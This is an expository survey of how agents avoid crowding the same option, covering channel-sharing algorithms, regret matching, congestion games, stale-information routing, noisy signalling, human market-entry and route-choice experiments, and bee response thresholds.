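In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, Cigler and Faltings (2014) found a way for agents to give different meanings to the same announcement. The idea came from Cavagna's discovery that a shared random string could replace the true record in the minority game. The agents in their paper are N wireless devices that share C channels, where N is at least C. If two devices transmit on the same channel at once, both fail and waste power. In every round, all the devices see the same random number from 0 to K − 1, which is unrelated to the channels.

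Each agent keeps a table that lists a channel, or "stay quiet", for every possible number. At first, it fills the table with random channels. When a number comes up, the agent looks up its entry and does the following:

- If the entry is a channel, it transmits. After a success, it keeps the entry. After a collision, it changes the entry to "stay quiet" with probability *p*.
- If the entry is "stay quiet", it listens to a random channel. If that channel is free, it enters the channel in its table and uses it the next time the number comes up.

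The agents compete for the channels separately for each number. Eventually, each channel has exactly one agent for every number, but the agents that get a channel differ from number to number. The numbers come up at random, so the agents take turns.

Cigler and Faltings prove that the agents get there with certainty, and that for large groups the expected number of rounds grows no faster than

(K log K + 2K) × C/(1 − *p*) × (C + (log N)/*p*).

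The number of agents hardly matters because it enters only through its logarithm. The proof for a single channel and a single number shows why. Each collision removes a fraction *p* of the competing agents on average, so the number of competitors soon falls to one or zero. If it falls to zero, all the agents hear that the channel is free and compete again. But the chance of ending with one agent is at least 1 − *p*, so they rarely have to start over many times.

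More numbers make the result fairer, because an agent that loses for one number may win for another. Cigler and Faltings measure this with *Jain's index*, the square of the average share divided by the average squared share. It is 1 if all agents have equal shares. For their method, the expected value is

CK/(CK + N − C).

Suppose the bar had 60 numbered seats and two people who picked the same seat both had a bad evening. With one signal value, 60 people would get a seat every week and 40 would never get one, for an index of 0.6. With ten values, each person would have a seat for six of the values on average, and usually for four to eight, for an index of 0.94. Agents need many more values to share a scarcer resource evenly. If 64 agents share one channel and use 64 values, more than a third of the agents never transmit.

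Using more values to increase fairness slows learning, because the agents have to learn an assignment for each one. In simulations, learning time grew roughly in proportion to K. Fairness also increased without more values when agents that already had many turns gave way more readily after a collision.

Cigler and Faltings report that Wang and colleagues used the method in a real wireless network, with the transmitted data as the signal. The network carried two to three times as much traffic as one using a standard method in which devices transmit at random.

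The final assignment is an equilibrium, but selfish agents may not follow the rule that leads to it. An agent that never gives way after a collision will eventually drive the others off a channel. Cigler and Faltings assume that the agents cooperate, and suggest that charging for access could make the rule attractive to selfish agents.

### Regret matching

Selfish agents may also come close to a correlated equilibrium without a separate signal. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) proposes a rule called *regret matching*. Suppose a driver took road A yesterday. The driver looks back at every day on road A and works out how much better those days would have gone in total on road B, with everyone else's choices unchanged. This total gain, divided by the number of days played so far, is the driver's *regret*. If it is positive, the driver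 switches to B with a probability proportional to it. Otherwise, the driver stays on A.

Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if everyone follows this rule, the long-run frequencies of the group's joint choices approach the set of correlated equilibria. A pattern of play is a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has any regret, meaning that no player would have gained by consistently replacing one choice with another. Hart and Mas-Colell describe the common history as a natural coordination device, since all players respond to the same past. This rule requires a record of everyone's choices, but in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, they obtain a similar result with a modified rule that needs only a player's own choices and payoffs.

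The theorem does not imply that the group will do well, because some correlated equilibria are wasteful, such as the one in which everyone at the bar randomises and gains nothing. Nor does it imply steady turn-taking. Two agents that take perfect turns using a channel have no regret, and an agent without regret repeats its last choice, so they stop alternating. When Cigler and Faltings tried regret matching on their channels, it always ended with the same C agents holding the channels and the others shut out.

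### Choices that stand out

Obvious choices like Schelling's meeting spots are called *focal points*, and agents can coordinate on them without any history. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues gave more than 20 language models questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They scored the answers by multiplying the chance that two players match by the number of options, so random answers score about 1.

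On the Amsterdam questions, people who were trying to match scored 1.85, models from Meta's Llama family scored 2.24, and models from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 1.92. When told simply to pick an option, people scored only 1.12, but the Llama models still scored 2.02 and the Qwen models 1.77. So the models made similar choices even when they had no reason to. They often picked the first option on the list, and more reasoning did not make them better at matching. A habit like this helps agents meet, but it would crowd together agents that need to spread out if they see the options in the same order.

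Focal points can help agents divide things up if the agents can see a difference between themselves. Visible positions can distinguish them, as names or private memories do in other cases. Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which two players at different squares of a board separately decide who should get each of several discs. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, but if they disagree, both receive a penalty. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, playing against recorded human choices, did about as well as a program that gives every disc to the nearest player.

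### When roles break down

Roles based on memory are vulnerable to agents that forget. Cigler and Faltings simulated 32 agents sharing one channel, where each agent had a small chance in every round of restarting with a new random table. With 160 signal values, a restart probability of about 1 in 10,000 reduced the group's performance to that of random access, which transmits successfully only 37% of the time. At that rate, some agent restarts about every 312 rounds, so each value comes up only about twice between restarts. With 32 values, the group could tolerate restarts about ten times as often. More values make the agents' turns fairer but give them more to relearn. Restarts did much less damage when the group had 16 channels, because a restarted agent could disturb only one channel at a time.

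Newcomers can make access unequal even when the group finds a new assignment. In another simulation, a quarter of the agents started together and the rest joined one at a time. When newcomers to a single channel tried to transmit on every signal value, the last quarter to join ended up with about 4.5 times as much access as the first quarter. When newcomers claimed only a fair share of the values, they ended up with about a fifth as much as the first quarter. They ran into an established agent on every value they tried and often gave way, while each established agent faced few challenges.

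Rosenski and colleagues describe how a newcomer can get stuck on the worse option under an earlier method called MEGA. Suppose one player has settled on the better of two arms when a second arrives. The second player collides whenever it tries that arm, so it cannot find out how good the arm is. If the first player then leaves, the second may keep using the worse arm for a very long time, because players using MEGA explore less and less.

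Their solution is for all the players to forget what they have learned and restart Musical Chairs together at regular intervals, using a shared clock. No mistake then lasts longer than one interval, but the players lose some reward during each new learning phase. In simulations where players kept arriving and leaving, this method did worse than MEGA over 500,000 rounds but better over six million.

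Mistaken observations also cause trouble, some kinds more than others. Cigler and Faltings's group of 32 started to lose much of its traffic when about 1% of reports were wrong about whether a transmission had succeeded or a channel was free, but it could cope with agents misreading the shared signal up to about 10% of the time. With one channel, this is probably because 31 agents are waiting at any moment, and any of them may transmit after a false report that the channel is free. An agent that misreads the signal looks up the wrong entry in its table, but that entry is usually also "stay quiet".

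A change in capacity can make the old roles useless. If the bar closes a room and can hold only 50 people, the 60 regulars remember that they all used to go, but their memories don't determine which ten should now stay home, so they have to draw again. If a new place opens up, Rosenski and colleagues' settled players don't look for it until the next restart, while Cigler and Faltings's quiet agents keep listening, so one of them will eventually find it.

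## What makes such a group settle, and does settling make it efficient?

When the bar loses a room and its regulars have to draw again, they may find new roles within a few weeks or swing between crowded and empty nights for years. The outcome depends on how many of them react at once, how strongly they react, and whether they all interpret the news the same way.

### One move at a time

Suppose 100 drivers choose between two roads, and the delay on each road equals the number of cars on it. At the start, 82 drivers use road A. If only one driver at a time can change roads, the first to leave A cuts their delay from 82 to 19. After 32 such moves, each road has 50 cars. Nobody then wants to move, because switching would raise a driver's delay from 50 to 51.

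The economist Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that a process like this comes to an end in every congestion game, a class that includes the bar problem, as Bell notes. He gave each arrangement of the agents a number, now called its *potential*. To calculate it, imagine that the agents at each option arrived one by one, and add up the delays they met on arrival:

Φ = the sum over all options *r* of *d<sub>r</sub>*(1) + *d<sub>r</sub>*(2) + … + *d<sub>r</sub>*(*n<sub>r</sub>*).

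Here *n<sub>r</sub>* is the number of agents at option *r*, and *d<sub>r</sub>*(*k*) is the delay there when *k* agents use it. With 82 cars on road A and 18 on road B, the potential is 3,403 + 171 = 3,574. When one driver moves from A to B, the sum for A loses its last term, 82, and the sum for B gains a term of 19. The potential falls by 63, which equals the reduction in that driver's delay.

In a congestion game, whenever a single agent makes a move that helps it, the potential falls. The group can never return to an arrangement it has left, because the potential there is higher. Since there are only finitely many arrangements, the moves have to stop, and they stop only when no agent can gain by moving, which is a Nash equilibrium. At the bar, agents seek payoffs rather than avoid delays, so each move that helps the agent making it raises the potential instead. The potential goes up by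 1 with each of the first 60 guests and down by 1 with each guest after that, so it peaks at 60 guests.

The argument fails when agents move together. Each of the 82 drivers on road A would save 63 by switching to road B alone. If they all switch, road B has 100 cars and the potential rises to 5,050. Each saving depends on the other drivers staying put, so the 82 savings can't be added together.

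Agents can move one at a time only if they have current figures and some way to decide whose turn it is. Identical agents who cannot communicate face the original problem again when they try to settle on an order. If their figures are current, they can avoid this problem by reconsidering at random moments. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (2020) notes that computers choosing paths through a network are certain to converge if they know the up-to-date costs.

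### Adding some inertia

Agents who have to move simultaneously can use *inertia*, meaning that an agent who would gain by moving sometimes stays put. Suppose each driver who would gain by moving flips a coin and moves only on heads. In any round before the group settles, there is some chance that exactly one driver moves. A long enough run of such rounds takes the group to an equilibrium, where it stays because no driver would gain by moving. Because the rounds continue indefinitely, such a run eventually occurs.

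Settling can take a very long time. If drivers on the busier road each flip a coin to decide whether to switch, about 41 of the 82 drivers leave road A, then about 30 of the 59 on road B leave. The group ends up alternating, with about 67 cars on one road and then on the other. An even split in one step from there requires exactly 17 of the 67 to move, and the chance of that is about 1 in 44,000.

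Drivers who know the size of the surplus can do much better. If each of the 82 moves with probability 32/82, the expected result is an even split. The same rule brought the bar to exactly 60 guests in about four weeks. So agents that move simultaneously can settle quickly if they match their response to the imbalance. *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing on Networks*, by Berenbrink, Hoefer and Sauerwald, proves a similar result for selfish agents spread over a network of identical machines. The agents far outnumber the machines and move at the same time, using only local information, but with suitable rules for moving they still converge rapidly.

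### Losers who rarely switch

In the minority game, agents learn only which side won, so they can't match their response to the size of the surplus. Reents, Metzler and Kinzel (2000), in *A New Stochastic Strategy for the Minority Game*, studied a rule that uses only this information. Winners stay where they are, and each loser switches sides with probability *p*.

In a close round about half of the N agents lose, so about *p*N/2 of them switch. Call this number *x*. If one side has a surplus much larger than *x*, about *x* agents leave it in each round and the surplus shrinks. When the surplus is down to about *x*, the movers can carry the group past the even split, but only by about the number who moved. The imbalance therefore stays roughly as small as *x*, however large the group is. Reents and colleagues calculate that when *p* = 2*x*/N and N is large, the variance of the group's total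 is

1 + 4*x* + 4*x*²/3.

For *x* = 1 this is about 6.3, with a thousand agents or a million. Coin tosses would give a variance of N.

If *p* stays the same as the group grows, the number of movers grows too, and the group swings. Let *m* be the fraction of agents on the larger side. A fraction *pm* of the group leaves it, so the other side then has 1 − *m* + *pm*. In a steady swing this equals *m*, which gives

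*m* = 1/(2 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.4, the larger side has 62.5% of the agents, and which side is larger changes every round. The difference between the sides is now a fixed fraction of N, so the variance grows with N². Dividing the variance by N gives a volatility of (N*p*² + 4(1 − *p*))/(2 − *p*)².

A small *p* makes the group slow to recover from a large imbalance. If everyone starts on one side, a fraction (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup> is still there after *t* rounds. When *p* is small, half the group has left after about 0.69/*p* rounds, or 0.35N/*x* rounds.

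| Rule for losers | Volatility, 1,001 agents | Volatility, 10,001 agents | Rounds to recover, 1,001 agents | Rounds to recover, 10,001 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 switches per round | 0.006 | 0.0006 | 350 | 3,500 |
| About 10 switch per round | 0.17 | 0.017 | 34 | 350 |
| Each switches with probability 0.4 | 63 | 626 | 2 | 2 |

The boundary between the two kinds of behaviour is where *p* is proportional to 1/√N. In a group a hundred times as large, each agent must be a tenth as likely to switch to avoid the large swings, and a hundredth as likely to keep the number of agents moving each round at the same few. Agents therefore need to know roughly how large the group is.

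Selfish agents also have some reason to be reluctant to switch. *Evolutionary Minority Games* gives each agent its own probability *q* of switching after a loss and works out how often it wins. Suppose the winning side changes every round. An agent that has just won stays and loses the next round, while one that has just lost wins the next round only if it stays, which has probability 1 − *q*. An agent therefore wins a fraction (1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*) of its rounds, which is 37.5% for *q* = 0.4 but 50% for an agent that never switches.

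A group that rarely switches leaves little to exploit. *Neural Networks, Game Theory and Time Series Generation* reports that the rule with a small *p* is robust to players who use other strategies and is *evolutionarily stable*, meaning roughly that a few players with a different rule cannot do better and take over. An observer may be able to predict which side will win next, but the majorities are so narrow that a player who joins that side will probably make it lose.

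### Reacting to old news

Agents with outdated information have to react even more gently, like the drivers with late traffic news. Fischer and Vöcking (2005), in *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, study a very large number of agents who send traffic through a network. A bulletin board lists the delay on every link and is updated at regular intervals. Between updates, each agent compares its path with another at random moments and may switch.

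If drivers always switch to the path that looks better, they oscillate however often the board changes. Suppose there are two identical roads, each driver reconsiders once a day on average, and the board changes every *T* days. Between updates, a fraction e<sup>−*T*</sup> of the drivers on the slower road do not reconsider, and the rest switch. By the same reasoning as for the losers who switch, the busier road has a fraction 1/(1 + e<sup>−*T*</sup>) of the drivers once the swings are steady. This is 73% with daily updates and 52.5% with ten updates a day, so more frequent updates make the swings smaller.

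The agents can settle if they switch with a probability that depends on how much better the other path looks. Suppose the delay on each of the two roads rises by β minutes as its share of the drivers goes from zero to one, and each minute of advantage adds α to the probability of switching. If a fraction ½ + *e* of the drivers use one road, the board shows a difference of 2β*e* minutes. Near the even split, a fraction of about αβ*T* × *e* of all the drivers then leaves that road before the next update. The gain is αβ*T*, which must stay below 2 for the group to settle, as in the earlier feedback loop.

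For example, suppose a road takes 40 minutes longer when everyone uses it than when it is empty, and the board changes every five days. Each minute of advantage can then add at most one percentage point to a driver's probability of switching. If the delay rose twice as steeply with traffic, or the board changed half as often, the limit would be half a percentage point.

Fischer and Vöcking attribute the difficulty of avoiding oscillation to the same two quantities, the steepness of the delays and the maximum age of the information. *Dynamic Selfish Routing* (Fischer, 2007) gives a result for whole networks. For any finite interval between updates, agents converge to an equilibrium in which nobody has a faster path available if they reduce their rate of switching in inverse proportion to the interval and to the maximum slope of the delays.

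Such caution may slow the group less than it seems to. Fischer shows that with a suitable way of choosing which paths to compare, the time needed to get close to equilibrium depends on the maximum slope only through its logarithm. The main limit on speed is *elasticity*, the percentage by which delay rises when traffic rises by 1%. A delay proportional to the cube of the traffic, for example, has an elasticity of 3. Fischer also designed a protocol for Internet routers based on this approach, and it converged quickly in detailed simulations.

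A cautious driver sometimes stays on a road it believes is slower. While the others adjust gradually, the faster road stays faster for a while, so an impatient driver can gain by switching at once. Smooth rules are therefore safest where a designer installs them, or where agents have another reason to follow them.

### Agents that differ

A group can also respond gently when each of its members responds abruptly, as long as they don't all respond at the same point. Suppose each person at the bar goes if last week's attendance was below a personal threshold. If everyone's threshold is 60, the bar alternates between full and empty. Now let 40 people always go and 15 never go, while the other 45 have the thresholds 11, 13, 15 and so on up to 99. After a week with 100 guests, attendance goes

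40, 70, 55, 62, 59, 60, 60, …

and stays at 60.

The group settles because, on average, two extra guests change the plans of only about one person. If there were more than one threshold for each attendance level near 60, the swings would grow instead of shrinking. People who differ in how much they enjoy the music or mind a crowd would have different thresholds for that reason alone.

Differences in delay can help in the same way. For drivers who all see figures one round old, the gain has to stay below 1. Suppose instead that half of them see the latest figures and the other half see figures two rounds old, so the average age is the same. The imbalance then follows

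*e*<sub>t+1</sub> = *e*<sub>t</sub> − (*g*/2)*e*<sub>t</sub> − (*g*/2)*e*<sub>t−2</sub>,

and it dies away for any gain below 2. The mixed group can react twice as strongly because the two halves often push in different directions.

Something has to keep these differences in place, because a mixture that agents find on their own can drift, as it did in Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations. A lasting mixture can also be inefficient. If the 15 people who never go to the bar became regulars, attendance would settle at 70, and the bar would be overcrowded every week.

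### Allowing for one's own effect

When 101 agents split 51 to 50 in the minority game, each of the 51 losers gives a point to any of its tables that listed the other side. But if any one of them had switched, the other side would have had 51 agents and lost. An agent that scores its tables this way ignores its own effect on the result. Economists call this *price-taking*, because traders often act as if their own purchases did not affect the price. As De Martino and Marsili explain, the usual justification is that one trader in a large market makes a negligible difference.

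Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, show that the difference is not negligible for the group. In their version of the game, an agent gains or loses the amount by which one side outnumbers the other, and it gives a bonus η to the table it is using. If an unused table would have sent a price-taker to the opposite side, the agent overrates that table by 2, because switching sides would have changed that amount by 2. If the table would have sent it to the same side, there is no error. The error averages about 1 over many histories, so a bonus of η = 1 roughly corrects it.

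With no bonus, agents remove as much predictability from the record as their tables allow, but this doesn't necessarily make the group steady. With a bonus of 1, they approach a Nash equilibrium in which each agent keeps to one table and the group's fluctuations are small. Marsili and colleagues give a formula for the lowest possible volatility in such an equilibrium. With one possible history per agent, the formula gives about 0.19 for agents with two tables, 0.02 for three and zero for four. Their simulations came close to these values, especially with few tables. Extra tables make price-taking agents do worse but help agents that allow for their own effect.

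Any positive bonus improves on none, and in large groups with few histories even a tiny one cuts the volatility by a substantial amount. To see why, suppose the agents choose between their tables at random and independently. Then

volatility ≈ H/N + 1 − G,

where H is the predictability and G measures how consistently agents stick to one table. G is 1 if they never change tables, and ½ if they use two tables equally often. When histories are few, many different patterns of play have an H of zero, so price-taking agents have no reason to prefer one of them to another. The bonus tips them towards the patterns with a high G, in which fewer agents switch at random.

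Agents can make the correction without working out what would have happened under every alternative. A small preference for the table in use achieves most of the effect, much as inertia does for drivers. Learning takes longer when there are more histories, because an agent has to try its tables against all of them. There are also so many equilibria that nobody can predict which agent will end up with which table. Marsili and colleagues worked mainly with shared random histories instead of the true record.

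### Changing the public report

An authority that publishes the figures can stop agents from all drawing the same conclusion without changing the agents. In *Signalling and obfuscation for congestion control* (Mareček, Shorten and Yu, 2018), the authority adds a separate random error to each agent's copy of the figures. The errors average zero, so the reported figures are correct on average.

Their main example has 40 agents and two options. Option A costs 1.2 plus the fraction of agents using it. Option B costs 1 + 1/(22(1.08 − *b*)), where *b* is the fraction using it, so its cost stays low until it is nearly full. The average cost is lowest, at 1.21, when eight agents use A. But if everyone then sees the exact costs, they all choose B because its cost is lower, and the average rises to 1.57. Next they all choose A, which raises the average to 2.2, and so on.

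Now suppose the random errors give each agent's estimate of the difference between the options a standard deviation of 0.3. After a round with the best split, each agent chooses A with probability 0.21, so about 8.6 agents go there on average. Mareček and colleagues find that a standard deviation of 0.3 is best for a single round after the best split.

Keeping the group there for many rounds takes more noise. According to their formula, when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, a small departure from balance grows by about half every round and switches direction each time. It shrinks only if the standard deviation is above about 0.45. They report that the average cost over 30 rounds can also come close to the minimum if the authority chooses the noise well. Too much noise would make the figures useless and send half the agents to each option, at an average cost of 1.39. To find the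 right amount, the authority has to know how the agents respond, including how many of them act on late signals.

Random errors in an official report may be hard to defend in public. Mareček and colleagues therefore use a truthful public report in their paper on r-extreme signalling. For each road, the authority publishes the lowest and highest travel times over the last *r* rounds. Suppose these are 10 and 30 minutes for road A, and 18 and 20 minutes for road B. A driver who considers only the best case takes A, and one who considers only the worst case takes B. If each driver gives the best case a weight of ω and the worst case a weight of 1 − ω, those with ω above 0.56 choose A. If ω is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across drivers, about 44% take A.

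Mareček and colleagues prove that the distribution of traffic converges to the same limit from any starting point if the ranges cover the whole history, the mix of attitudes among drivers varies at random from round to round, and travel times do not rise too steeply with traffic. The number of cars on a road can still change every day, but the frequency with which each number occurs settles.

They tested shorter histories by simulation. On a standard model of the road network in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, ranges led to considerably lower total travel times than the best known equilibrium. However, most of their simulations cap the delay on roads over capacity, which understates how much crowding slows traffic. The method also depends on drivers having different attitudes. If they all weigh the best and worst cases the same way, they rank the roads alike and move together again.

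A third approach is to change what the options are worth. Polenakis and colleagues make the bar a player that sets its own prices to maximise long-run profit while avoiding overcrowding and bankruptcy. The customers see only some of the other guests, and the bar and its customers learn about each other. Polenakis and colleagues ask whether this makes the outcome more efficient or only lets the bar take more of the benefit.

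With the earlier payoffs, it can do both. When everyone goes with the best common probability, 0.498, a visit is worth 0.96 on average. If the bar charges 0.96, visiting is worth the same as staying home, so the best common probability is also the equilibrium. The bar collects all the benefit, about 48 a night. It can't earn more with a different price, because its takings equal the group's total benefit, which is already as high as independent choices can make it. If the bar divided the money equally among all 100 people, each would get 0.48.

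The price corrects how often people go, but customers who apply the same fixed rule to the same price will still all come or all stay away. Seeing different parts of the room could help them act differently, because they would then have different ideas of how crowded it was.

### Steady, efficient and fair

A group can be steady without being efficient, like the 50 people who go to the bar every night and leave ten places empty. Reaching a Nash equilibrium does not guarantee efficiency either. In the example with 40 agents, improving moves made one at a time end with three agents on option A and an average cost of 1.29, about 7% more than the best split. The best split puts eight agents on option A at a cost of 1.40 each, while the others have a cost of 1.16, so some of the eight would leave. The gap arises because Rosenthal's potential adds up the cost that each agent meets on arrival but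 leaves out what that agent adds to everyone else's cost, so the arrangement with the lowest potential may not have the lowest total cost.

With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a very large group would settle with about 26% on option A, at an average cost of 1.22, which is lower than at the equilibrium. The noise helps because errors push a group towards an even split, and in this example the best arrangement is closer to even than the equilibrium is. If the best arrangement were further from even than the equilibrium, the same errors would make a steady group less efficient.

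Learning from one's own payoffs can lead to an outcome that is steady and efficient but unfair. Bell used three simple learning rules to simulate 30 people deciding whether to go to a bar with room for 60% of them. Everyone started at the symmetric mixed equilibrium, going with probability 0.6. Average attendance could stay near capacity, but the individual probabilities quickly moved away from 0.6. In the long run they tended towards 1 (always going) or 0 (never going), or stuck for a time at values that were not an equilibrium.

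Like the two taxis' coin toss, the mixed equilibrium is fragile because small differences between agents reinforce themselves. In Marsili and colleagues' analysis of the minority game, the expected squared imbalance is linear in each agent's probability, so an agent can always move to a probability of 0 or 1 without making the group less steady. The best states are therefore ones in which every agent has a fixed role instead of randomizing.

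Luck or a trivial difference can decide who gets which role. Bell ran one learner twice against 29 people with fixed habits, using the same random numbers. The learner's starting probability was 0.565477 in one run and 0.565465 in the other. After 10,000 rounds, the two probabilities differed by about 0.72.

A group can also do badly for a long time before its members settle into fixed roles. One of Bell's rules averages all past payoffs, so it reacts more slowly as experience builds up. She combined 15 learners using this rule with 15 people who each went with probability 0.45. The learners soon all went every time, which made the bar overcrowded on 96% of nights, and they took hundreds of rounds to start responding to the crowding.

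If the 100 people at the original bar sort themselves into those who always go and those who never do, the 40 who stay home get nothing. Their expected payoff would be no higher at the symmetric mixed equilibrium, but they would each get 0.48 on average if everyone went with the best common probability, or 0.6 if the group took turns. Whether sorting is a success depends on which of these outcomes the group could have reached instead.

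| What makes the group settle | What it requires | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent moves at a time | Current figures and some way to take turns | One move per round, and an equilibrium that may be wasteful |
| Inertia | A private coin, and ideally the size of the surplus | Very long waits if agents move too readily |
| Losers switch with a probability of order 1/N | The winning side and the approximate size of the group | Recovery time that grows with the group |
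| A weak response to old figures | The age of the figures and the steepness of the delays | Slower adjustment, and a temptation to move early |
| Different thresholds or delays | A lasting and suitable mixture of agents | Unequal roles, and possibly the wrong attendance |
| A bonus for the table in use | The agent's own choices and the scale of the payoffs | Slow learning when there are many histories |
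| A different random error for each agent | A sender who knows how the agents respond | A wrong split if there is too much noise |
| Published ranges | Agents with different attitudes to risk | Traffic that still varies from day to day |
| Reinforcement learning | Only the agent's own payoffs | A slow start and permanent exclusion for some |

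## What happens among people, in insect colonies and on computer networks?

Since the 1990s, economists have paid volunteers to play *market entry games*, which closely resemble the bar problem. Each player decides whether to enter a market, and entering pays less as more players enter. The payoff usually falls by the same amount with each entrant, whereas in the bar problem it drops all at once when the sixty-first guest arrives.

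### Twenty people and a market

In *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players* (Sundali, Rapoport and Seale, 1995), groups of 20 people played a market entry game without talking to each other. *The Value of Cheap-Talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions* (Sundali and Seale, 2004) describes the design in more detail. Three groups played 100 rounds each. Before every round, a computer announced the market's capacity, *c*, an odd number from 1 to 19. Each player earned 1 for staying out or 1 + 2(*c* − *e*) for entering, where *e* was the number of entrants. In a Nash equilibrium in which no one randomises, either *c* or *c* − 1 players enter.

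In the first ten rounds, the number of entrants differed from this target by an average of 2.1 people. The average difference fell to 0.8 in the next ten rounds and stayed below 1 after that.

Random choice could do about as well. If all 20 players had entered independently with the symmetric equilibrium probability, (*c* − 1)/19, they would have missed by about 0.9 on average. But the players' individual policies differed considerably, so they were not all entering with this probability. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* reports that such differences do not diminish with practice.

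Differences like these can help. Suppose each player enters only if the capacity reaches a personal minimum, and the 20 players' minimums are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Then exactly *c* players enter when the capacity is *c*, and nobody randomises. Real players were not this orderly, but any spread of minimums makes entry rise gradually with capacity instead of jumping from zero to 20.

The gradual payoff may also matter. In *Tacit Coordination in a Decentralized Market Entry Game with Fixed Capacity*, Zwick and Rapoport (2002) studied markets that no more than a fixed number of firms could enter profitably, a setup closer to the bar. They found no evidence that the number of entrants converged to equilibrium.

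In their 2004 paper, Sundali and Seale had four new groups of 20 play 50 rounds each. Before choosing, players could signal "enter", "not enter" or nothing, and everyone saw the totals. In two groups the signals were free, and players signalled "enter" 69% of the time but entered only half the time. In the other two groups, anyone who acted against their signal paid a fine, and 98% of those who signalled "enter" did so. Neither kind of signal brought entry significantly closer to equilibrium, though Sundali and Seale point out that there was little room for improvement. The totals also gave every player the same information, so players could not use them to work out which of them should enter.

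### Who gets the places

Bell's simulated bar-goers eventually sorted into those who always went and those who never did. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, prove that two common models of learning predict the same sorting, at least approximately, in market entry games. They suspected that earlier experiments had not shown it because the experiments were too short or kept changing the capacity.

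Groups of six therefore played the same game for 100 rounds. Staying out paid $8, and entering paid $8 + $2 × (2.1 − *e*), where *e* is the number of entrants. One round in every 25 was drawn at random for payment. When two players enter, they get $8.20 each, and a third entrant would lower this to $6.20. The same two players should therefore end up entering every time.

In three groups, players saw only their own payoffs and did not know that other people were involved. In another three, players knew the payoff rule and saw how many players entered in each round. In the last three, they also saw what each numbered player had done. The table covers the last ten rounds, with the three groups in order.

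| What players saw | Average number of entrants | Players who always made the same choice, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Their own payoff | 1.1, 1.9, 2.3 | 2, 4, 4 |
| The payoff rule and the number of entrants | 2.1, 2.3, 3.0 | 2, 4, 3 |
| The payoff rule and every player's choice | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 6, 6, 4 |

Seeing individual choices helped players sort themselves into those who entered and those who stayed out, but learning the total number of entrants did not. In one group, the same two players entered every time from round 54 on, and in another from round 85. The third group kept the same two entrants for only seven rounds.

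The learning models predict no benefit from seeing individual choices, because a player's best response depends only on how many others enter. Duffy and Hopkins suggest that players may have tried to build a reputation as entrants. In the group that settled first, three players competed for the two places, and their average payoff fell to $6.20 in rounds 31 to 40 before one of them eventually gave up. This is the clearest case they found. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three groups for each kind of information.

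The game also gave people little reason to compete, since a place in the market was worth only 20 cents more than staying out. Forty people shut out of a bar they enjoy would lose much more.

### Two roads for 200 days

People may keep switching between options even when the group's average matches the equilibrium. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had groups of 18 students choose between a main road and a side road for 200 rounds. Travel time was 6 + 2*n* on the main road and 12 + 3*n* on the side road, where *n* was the number of people using that road. Each student earned 40 minus their travel time. In equilibrium, 12 students take the main road, six take the side road and everyone earns 10.

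Students in six groups learned only their own travel time, while those in the other six learned the times on both roads. On average, 5.98 students took the side road in the first six groups and 6.06 in the others. But in every group, the number kept fluctuating until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.53 and 1.94. The fluctuations were only slightly smaller when students learned both times.

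The total payoff falls by 5 for each unit of variance in the number of people on the side road. At the observed level of fluctuation, students therefore earned about 8% less than they would have at equilibrium.

The students did a little better than independent randomisers. Had they played the symmetric mixed equilibrium, the standard deviation would have been 1.98, and they would have changed roads 72% more often. Expressed as volatility, the students' results ranged from about 0.52 to 0.83, compared with 0.87 for the mixed equilibrium. Students who changed roads more often tended to earn less.

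Selten and colleagues also looked at how students reacted to a day's earnings. *Direct* responders tended to change roads after earning less than 10, as if they expected the crowd to stay where it was. *Contrary* responders tended to change after earning more than 10, because they expected others to rush to the better road. These two expectations resemble Arthur's forecasts of "the same as last week" and "the mirror image of last week". Of the students who ever changed roads, 44% were mainly direct, 14% were mainly contrary, and the rest showed no strong tendency.

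The mixture of direct and contrary responders weakens the group's reaction. After a crowded day on the main road, direct responders there tend to leave while contrary responders stay. If all 18 students had been strongly direct, everyone on the crowded road would have left together.

Such differences can develop among people who start out the same. Selten and colleagues simulated 18 identical learners who chose among four strategies: take the main road, take the side road, respond directly or respond contrarily. The strategies had starting weights of 4, 3, 3 and 2. After each round, a learner added its payoff to the weight of the strategy it had used, and it picked strategies with probabilities proportional to their weights. (It handled negative payoffs slightly differently.)

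Early luck matters a great deal in this model. If a learner happens to take the side road first and earns 10, that strategy's weight rises from 3 to 13 out of a new total of 22, and the learner then picks it 59% of the time instead of 25%. Many of the simulated players came to concentrate on one strategy, and the group fluctuated about as much as the real groups did.

The simulation shows that a shared learning rule, private random draws and private payoffs are enough to produce these patterns, but it does not show that the students began alike. Selten and colleagues tried 12,100 combinations of starting weights, and only this one matched all six measures they compared. They think some students probably brought their tendencies with them.

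### Why bees should not all start fanning at once

Honey bees keep their brood at about 35°C. When the nest gets too warm, some workers fan their wings to ventilate it, and when it gets too cold, some generate heat with their flight muscles. No bee assigns these jobs. According to the standard explanation, each worker has a *response threshold*, a level of stimulus above which she is likely to act.

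*A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* gives a common version of the rule. A worker with threshold θ responds to a stimulus *s* with probability

*s*<sup>*n*</sup>/(*s*<sup>*n*</sup> + θ<sup>*n*</sup>).

All the workers can share this formula and still behave differently if their thresholds differ. The exponent *n* determines how abruptly their response rises as the stimulus increases. If they all have the same threshold and *n* is 20, about 11% respond when the stimulus is 10% below the threshold and 87% when it is 10% above. If *n* is 2, the figures are 45% and 55%, so random choice makes the group's response gradual even when the thresholds are identical.

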